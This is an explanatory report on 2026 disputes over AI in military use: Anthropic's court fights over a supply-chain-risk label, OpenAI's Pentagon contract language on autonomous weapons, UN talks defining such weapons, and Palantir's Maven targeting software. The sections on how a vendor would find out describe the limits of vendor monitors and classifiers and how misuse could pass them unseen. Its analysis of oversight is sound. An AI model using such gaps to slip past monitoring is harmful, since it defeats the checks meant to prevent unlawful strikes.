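Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, which led to two court cases with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the company did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute in that case, which refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Lin permanently blocked the designation under that statute but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

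On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. It also held that good intentions are irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

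Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress used "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the verbs around it include "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably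 agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

In both rulings, the courts considered whether the government may punish or exclude a company for keeping a restriction on autonomous weapons. They have not had to decide which weapons the restriction covers.

### OpenAI's contract language

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published part of the text. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines.

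The contract itself is narrower. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also bars the system from taking over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies.

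The word "independently" narrows the ban considerably. If an officer approves each strike that a model proposes, however briefly the officer looks, the model is arguably not directing anything independently. The published language does not define autonomous weapons, but its next sentence cites Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon's definition probably applies.

The condition about human control is a bigger problem, because the directive only requires weapons to *allow* appropriate levels of human judgment, which need not include manual control. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no department policy requires human control of an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review, so the clause doesn't restrict that weapon. On a more generous reading, "human control" means whatever human role the directive requires, and the clause repeats a rule the Pentagon already had. Even then, a violation of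 the policy would also breach the contract and let OpenAI terminate it.

The sentence that cites the directive requires any AI used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to first go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing". This implies that the Pentagon may put AI in such weapons.

OpenAI and the Pentagon were more specific about surveillance than about weapons. After criticism of the deal, they added a ban on 2 March on deliberately tracking or monitoring US persons, including with personal data bought from companies. The published additions did not change the weapons clause. A comparable sentence on weapons might have forbidden using the model to choose a target unless a person had examined that target first, which would have set a limit without relying on the directive.

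The differences between the texts are easiest to see with three kinds of system:

| System | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that nominates targets for an officer to approve | Forbidden | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Air-defence battery that fires automatically while a crew supervises | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably allowed |
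| Drone that searches an area and attacks without asking anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden only if law or Pentagon policy requires human control |

So the two companies' Pentagon terms may differ over the drone, but both seem to allow the targeting software that armies already use. Neither company has published a contract term on how carefully an officer must check the targets the software proposes.

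### When Pentagon policy changes

OpenAI's clause depends on law and Pentagon policy, either of which the government can change. A contract can bind the parties to a rule as it stood on a certain date (a frozen reference) or to the rule as it currently stands (a moving reference). Under a moving reference, a change in the rule also changes the contract, without a new signature.

OpenAI says its contract with the Pentagon refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to the current standards even if it later relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that OpenAI appears to be wrong, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law.

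Howard and Versweyveld's conclusion fits the published words better. The ban applies where Pentagon policy "requires" human control. The verb is in the present tense and no date is given, so if the Pentagon repealed every such requirement, it could say the ban no longer applied to anything.

The sentence containing the ban has no date. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the sentence on testing cites the directive of 25 January 2023, but that date is attached to the testing requirement. Even if a court held that the 2023 version of the directive applied throughout, that version lets officials approve autonomous weapons and waive the senior review.

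To freeze the rule, a contract would need a phrase such as "as in force on 27 February 2026, regardless of later changes", or it could copy the requirements into its own text. The contract would then miss later changes that made the rule stricter, unless the parties agreed to follow whichever version is stricter. The Pentagon would have reasons to object, since it might have to use each vendor's model under a different edition of its own directive.

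Trump ordered an update to the directive in June. If the Pentagon has issued a new version without publishing it, and OpenAI's weapons clause refers to whichever version is current, the clause's meaning may already have changed.

The Pentagon can't change what Anthropic's restriction covers by revising its own policies, because "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't refer to any of them. But the phrase has no agreed definition, so the two sides can argue about what it covers. A clause that borrows the Pentagon's definitions is clearer, but the Pentagon can rewrite them. To avoid both problems, a company has to write its own definition into the contract.

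### How a company would find out

A restriction also does little if the company can't tell when a customer breaks it, and Anthropic had almost no way to tell whether the Pentagon was following its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has deployed a model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

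That leaves press reports and conversations with contractors. US forces reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to worry that the company might make its software stop working.

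A vendor that can't see how the military uses its model has to ask. In this case the Pentagon treated a question as evidence of disloyalty, which will probably discourage other vendors from asking. Contracts that required regular audits by cleared staff would make such questions routine.

To see more of how its model is used, OpenAI runs it in the cloud with its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests or answers). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the deployment. OpenAI says these arrangements let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It describes its staff as "in the loop", meaning that they help run the model, not that they approve attacks.

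These controls could catch some breaches. If the Pentagon connected the model directly to a weapon's fire control, OpenAI might notice a stream of machine-generated requests with no pause for a person to respond. But suppose an analyst asks the model to rank 30 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. OpenAI's classifier would receive the same request whether an officer then spent an hour on each vehicle or approved the whole list in a minute, because the review happens after the model has answered, probably on another company's software.

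OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its contract doesn't permit. This argument is strong in the case of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio. It's weaker for a weapon with a reliable link, because a model in a data centre could choose the targets and send the weapon their coordinates. It doesn't apply to targeting software, which can run in the cloud.

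In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms, which prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, against a military customer. In August the *Guardian*, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Earlier that year, Microsoft had said a review found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. After the new report, it brought in outside lawyers and examined its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, but did not open the customer's data. It found support for parts of the reporting. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

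Journalists uncovered this problem after Microsoft's own first review had missed it. Once Microsoft had the evidence, it could act quickly because it hosted the services. Anthropic couldn't have done the same with a deployed copy of Claude Gov. But the *Guardian* reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story, so losing the service may not have hurt it much. Billing records can also show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not how long an officer looked at a target before approving it.

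### Vendors that can switch a model off

The technical controls that make a usage policy enforceable may conflict with Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11. In it, the White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. Companies must also be unable to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves it unclear whether companies could also have the power to disable a system if the government approved.

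The memorandum covers what a vendor is able to do, so a vendor could conflict with it without ever switching anything off. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety software, can update its classifiers and can end the service if the Pentagon breaks the contract. Each of these powers looks like a way to prevent use. OpenAI signed before the memorandum, and it isn't publicly known whether the parties have changed the contract since.

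The memorandum does not prohibit usage restrictions as such. If the Pentagon promises not to use a model in autonomous weapons, that promise does not let the vendor switch the model off. Anthropic's arrangement, which gives it no access to the deployed model, therefore seems to fit the memorandum better than OpenAI's. The D.C. Circuit majority would probably add that Anthropic can still change Claude's behaviour when it trains the next version. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it for operations.

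The memorandum also directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The directive also covers subcontractors. A single refusal presumably would not count as a pattern. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing or urgent operations, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). If that happens, vendors may be able to keep their written restrictions but lose the tools that could detect or stop a breach.

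### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about accountability. After the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can remove Amodei. Another argument is practical, since a commander who uses models from four companies can't be expected to remember each company's definition of autonomy during an operation. A vague definition may also lead a cautious commander to avoid uses that the company would have allowed.

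In his February statement, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But he argued that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unreliable. In an email to Michael, he wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A manufacturer that refuses to certify a helicopter engine above a certain altitude isn't setting air force policy, and the air force can buy a different engine.

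If one company's models were far better than the rest, its refusal would largely decide what the military could do. But Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, which weakens his claim that Anthropic wanted a veto. Not buying Claude would have met most of the government's concerns. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted a broader exclusion because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. As Henderson warned, a company's right to decline means much less if using that right can get it labelled a security risk.

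AI models have improved a great deal since February, and a company that refuses a use because its model isn't reliable enough should be able to say what test result would change its mind. Anthropic did not give one in its public statements at the time. It also objected on moral grounds, saying that removing its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A seller can reasonably refuse on either ground, but its technical knowledge gives it special authority only on reliability.

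Congress could settle much of this by setting the limits in law. As of April it had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. A statute would apply to every vendor's model, and the Pentagon could not change it by rewriting a directive.

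## How states at the United Nations define autonomous weapons

Company terms and Pentagon directives apply only to the organisations that adopt them. Rules for every army would need an agreement between governments. Governments have been discussing one in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which began work the following year. The parties decide everything by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

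From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The group's mandate was to write the elements of an "instrument" without prejudging what kind, so states that oppose a treaty could help draft text that might become one. The parties agreed on a final version on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The group calls its definition a "working characterisation" because states remain free to change it.

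### Four definitions

The ICRC uses one of the broadest definitions, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Wyatt explains in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that this definition depends on control over a weapon's "critical functions", which are selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking targets. The definition applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is or whether a person is monitoring the weapon.

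China's definition is much narrower. In April 2018 China became the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to endorse a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons. As Wyatt describes it, China's definition of these weapons had five conditions:

- The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill, and its users intend it to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
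- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation and the target.
- It learns from its surroundings, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

China did not explain what a "task" is, so the condition on human control could apply to a single shot or to a whole mission. The conditions on stopping the weapon and on indiscriminate killing exclude the most weapons from the definition. Wyatt thinks it highly unlikely that any state would deploy a weapon it could not switch off, and the law of war already forbids weapons that can't be aimed at a lawful target. China could therefore support the ban and give up almost nothing. It may have meant to start with the worst weapons, a reasonable way to get a first agreement, but its definition would leave every other autonomous weapon outside the ban.

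In 2011, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions may not be predictable. Wyatt objects that this describes something close to general artificial intelligence and ignores the weapons that companies are developing. His objection is weaker now that AI agents can turn a general instruction into a long series of actions, though whether they understand the instruction is debatable. A bigger problem with the definition is that understanding has little to do with danger. A drone that dives at anything emitting a certain radar signal can hit the wrong target without understanding anything.

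The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. Its definition covers any combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening during those tasks. The components have to be "functionally integrated", meaning that they work together, so a radar, a computer and a launcher in three different places could count as one system.

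According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, in den Bosch put the word "identify" back into this version and added a clause to reassure states that thought the word would narrow the definition. Their concern was reasonable, because if an operator tells a drone to look for a certain model of tank, a lawyer could argue that the operator has already identified the target. Under the added clause, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. Under another clause, it still counts even if someone uses it only to destroy equipment.

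### A gun that fires by itself

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can override it. Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition and the experts' text. It does not meet China's definition because the sailor can stop it, as Wyatt points out, and because it does not meet the conditions on indiscriminate killing and learning. It does not meet Britain's definition because it cannot understand anyone's intent.

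The definitions can be applied to other systems in the same way:

| System | ICRC | China, 2018 | Britain, 2011 | Experts' text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone that hunts for radars and that its crew can recall | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone that plans its own attacks from a general order and that its crew can recall | Covered | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
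| Software that nominates targets for an officer to approve | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

China's definition is so narrow that no weapon in the table meets it, and probably no weapon now in service does. The broad definitions cover too much. If states banned everything they cover, navies would have to give up a defence they have relied on for decades.

Many states want to solve this by separating the definition from the ban. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by a group of them, describes a "two-tier" approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of others. Under the December text, which follows this approach, states may not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and they should keep the rest within limits on targets, area and time. A navy could keep Phalanx under these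 rules. States would then argue mostly about what each tier contains rather than what counts as autonomous.

The ICRC wants more prohibitions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC would also restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In its example, soldiers borrow a civilian bus for a day. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. Earlier drafts limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not.

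### When a person has already picked the target

The experts spent much of their last week on paragraph 25, which contains the definition. On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

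This is stricter than the US directive, under which a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if people intend to use it that way. A drone that can carry out a whole attack alone would still be in the UN category even if its unit always asked a person first.

However, the paragraph exempts cases where people have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system chooses what to attack does not qualify. The Pentagon's glossary makes almost the same distinction, and both become unclear once a tank formation has scattered.

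The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a session in which Ireland's delegate called the exemption a "loophole". The delegate argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exemption to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had chosen every member of the group. South Korea agreed with the chair that moving the word "specific" would make it redundant, and the chair kept his own word order.

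Bangladesh had the better argument. An officer who selects "the brigade's vehicles" has picked out a particular group but may not have looked at any of its 200 vehicles, one of which could be an ambulance. In den Bosch's explanation excludes a mere class of targets but does not settle whether the officer must know what each vehicle is. The explanation was also spoken, and states that negotiate the next text may read the words differently.

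### What human control would require of an operator

Campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Article 36, a British organisation that helped to popularise the phrase, argues in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states must not permit any weapon or practice that lacks such control. The phrase usually means that a person knows what the weapon will do and what surrounds the target, and can direct or stop the attack.

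"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Wyatt cites the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who thought a weapon used by police would still be under meaningful human control if a person had authorised the specific target and use of force, even if the weapon fired later.

The rolling text instead calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording is a compromise, since "judgement" is close to the American standard and "control" to the campaigners'. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepted either phrase, arguing that the content matters more than the term. It objected that the rolling text described human control as necessary without clearly prohibiting weapons that lack it.

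Suppose an officer sends ten drones into a valley to destroy enemy trucks. Under the December text, the officer should work within a responsible chain of command, and a person should assess whether the attack is lawful. Someone should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The drones should not be able to change their mission significantly by themselves, and they should have an off switch "and/or" a way to destroy or deactivate themselves, so a timer that deactivates them would be enough. The officer could take all of these steps before launch, without ever seeing the trucks.

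Under Heyns's test, the officer would have to authorise an attack on each truck. Under the fuller version of meaningful human control, the officer would also need to know who else uses the road and have a way to call off the drones if a bus appeared. The US standard of appropriate human judgment might require any of these, depending on the circumstances.

Human control doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had decided to fire. Wyatt concludes that human control has to come with robust checks and thorough training of operators and commanders.

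An officer also needs to be able to predict what the drones will do in order to know when to switch them off. An early version of the rolling text called on states to make the effects of autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. That language was gone by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch wanted it restored. The July draft had a similar requirement, which the ICRC called essential to making human control meaningful, but it was removed again in September.

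In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the September text. Besides the words on predictability, the negotiating group cut references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.

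States already disagree about what the references to control and judgment commit them to. Türkiye put on record that these references create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also holds that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person authorised earlier. Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If every state chooses its own form of control, almost any practice can meet the requirement. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, another delegate gave a practical reason for keeping the concept, which is that a court needs to find the person responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime.

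### Automation bias and targeting software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The December text has one line on it, which is that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It does not specify the measures or how a state would know whether they work. Elsewhere it recommends understandable controls and training in what the weapon can and can't do, both of which might help.

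This line applies only to autonomous weapons, where the operator's main jobs are to decide whether to launch and perhaps to watch. It does not cover an officer who approves strikes from a software-generated list, even though that officer relies on a machine's advice for every target.

The rolling text's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems. Software that ranks buildings for an air force to attack does not carry out the attack, and a person intervenes first. The July 2024 version explicitly excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The December 2025 version has no such sentence, but the software still falls outside its definition. If an army connected the software to a launcher and removed the person, the combination would presumably become an autonomous weapon. The text does not define "intervention", so it sets no minimum for what a person must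 do to keep a system outside the definition.

In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the experts, the United States asked when a decision-maker may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The question applies equally to an officer reading a target list and one launching a drone. The December text gives no specific answer, although it requires everyone to follow the law of war.

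An earlier draft may have come closer. According to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed a safeguard on human review of targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch does not mention this among the September cuts. Even if the safeguard had survived, it might not have applied to targeting software, because the text was about autonomous weapons.

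A treaty based on the experts' definition would not cover most AI used in targeting, though campaigners often speak as if a treaty would cover both this AI and autonomous weapons. After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen of the Stop Killer Robots coalition said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already on the battlefield. Article 36's demand for human control over any *practice* in the use of force could cover this AI, but the experts did not write their definition that broadly.

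### The November 2026 mandate

The experts could only make recommendations. The next step was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and overran into the early hours of 21 November.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

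Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The mandate weakened over the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account, though he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, states had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording they have not agreed on. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen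 was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text. The states adopted that version.

Under the mandate, the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons within the law of war, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Conference president Julien Thöni expects the work to show which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows states to regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant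 achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

Russia's position has hardly changed. It told the preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons may help armies follow the law. The United States opposes binding rules and prefers voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

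ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. Distinction, proportionality and precautions do already apply to every weapon, but these rules don't specify how much a person must know before leaving the choice of target to a machine. The experts' text partly addresses this with limits on area, duration and targets, but in the December version states only "should" apply them. Many of the text's firmer provisions repeat existing law. A treaty that copied it would therefore add few new obligations, though it would give states a common definition to argue from.

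Making the instrument binding will require consensus again, so Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028. Løvold thinks states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997 by concluding their own treaty outside the CCW, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined it.

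## How targeting software shortens the time for each decision

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Geneva definition leaves out, is the US military's main software for nominating targets. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and trained software to recognise objects in drone video. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said in September that more than 100,000 people use the system, up from about 50,000 in January.

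### One target, from sensor to launcher

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested an AI targeting program at their base in North Carolina. The program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024). The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The corps' first experiment with Maven, that August, did not go especially well (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). By 2022 the system was central to how the corps handled targets.

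Targeting an enemy tank today would involve roughly the same steps, but each would draw on far more data. In 2024 the version of Maven at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places.

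Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search video and put a labelled yellow box around objects such as tanks. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. This check is quick and covers only what the object is, so an analyst could correctly confirm the label "truck" on a truck that belongs to a farmer.

The system then puts the detection on a map with its other data about that place, such as a radio signal, an earlier sighting or the position of friendly troops. If the tank looks worth attacking, an operator can nominate it, and the software sends the request and supporting data to the people who choose targets. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and launchers that could hit the tank, and operators can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

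The request goes up the chain of command. Once someone approves it, Maven automatically passes the target data and the order to fire to the Army's artillery control system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one source of error. But if the coordinates are wrong, the software passes them on just as fast. In Afghanistan in 2001, US soldiers were calling in a strike when their device's battery died. When the device came back on, it had reset the target's coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans.

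*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. She said Maven's developers had counted six points in the decision process where a person took part. The software was replacing people at three of those points and leaving them as supervisors at one. A person still made the final decision to strike. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, so people may do less now.

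### What language models add

Computer vision produces more detections than anyone can review. Language models such as Claude let an analyst ask about them in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can process thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and decide how to respond. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action, and advanced parts of the plan in the same window. CSIS also describes tools that answer questions about uploaded documents and help decide which intelligence the US may share with allies.

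These answers are harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can look at to see whether there is a tank in it. A model's conclusion that a battalion is getting ready to move may rest on thousands of detections over several weeks, and checking it properly could take more time than the model saved.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In May, GZERO Media (2026) reported her figure that Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had language models, though processing a target doesn't mean attacking it. The two figures agree, but both come through the same reporter, so they are weaker evidence than two independent measurements.

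### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measurement of Maven comes from exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and build up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps' targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

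Probasco withheld details of the system because the military still uses it, and she doesn't explain how anyone scored "performance". She also gives no error rate, although exercise planners know what every practice target is and could have calculated one. The commander who championed the project judged its progress by targeting efficiency.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the comparison Probasco published was of staff numbers. A team that does the same work with 1% of the people spends 1% of the working hours on each target, but the target may still take just as long to get from detection to strike.

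The time saved may have come from analysis as well as from gathering data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said in March that before such tools "we were spending like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" the data and 97% gathering it. If this was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people can't match that, even if software does all the gathering. Either they analysed each target less, the software took over some of the analysis, or many of the 2,000 had other jobs. Cukor was speaking loosely, and the last explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Still, his numbers don't support the idea that people think about each target as much as they used to while software gathers the data.

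### Seconds per decision

Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target, Probasco reports. The time this leaves for each decision depends on how many people share the work:

seconds per decision = reviewers × 3,600 / decisions per hour

Twenty reviewers have 72,000 seconds of working time between them in an hour. Spread over 1,000 decisions, that is 72 seconds each. Other inputs give very different answers:

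| Reviewers | Decisions per hour | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| 5 | 1,000 | 18 seconds |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 100 | 12 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 hours |

The formula assumes that one person handles each decision. If two people have to check every target, each has 36 seconds per target instead of 72. The formula also assumes that reviewers do nothing else.

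The 72-second figure is only an illustration. It combines a staffing level from exercises with a rate the Army hopes to reach, and no source reports that a 20-person cell has worked at that rate. Some of the 20 people presumably run sensors or talk to launcher crews and don't review anything. It's also unclear what the Army would count as a decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives the goal as 1,000 "tactical decisions", which might include choosing a launcher.

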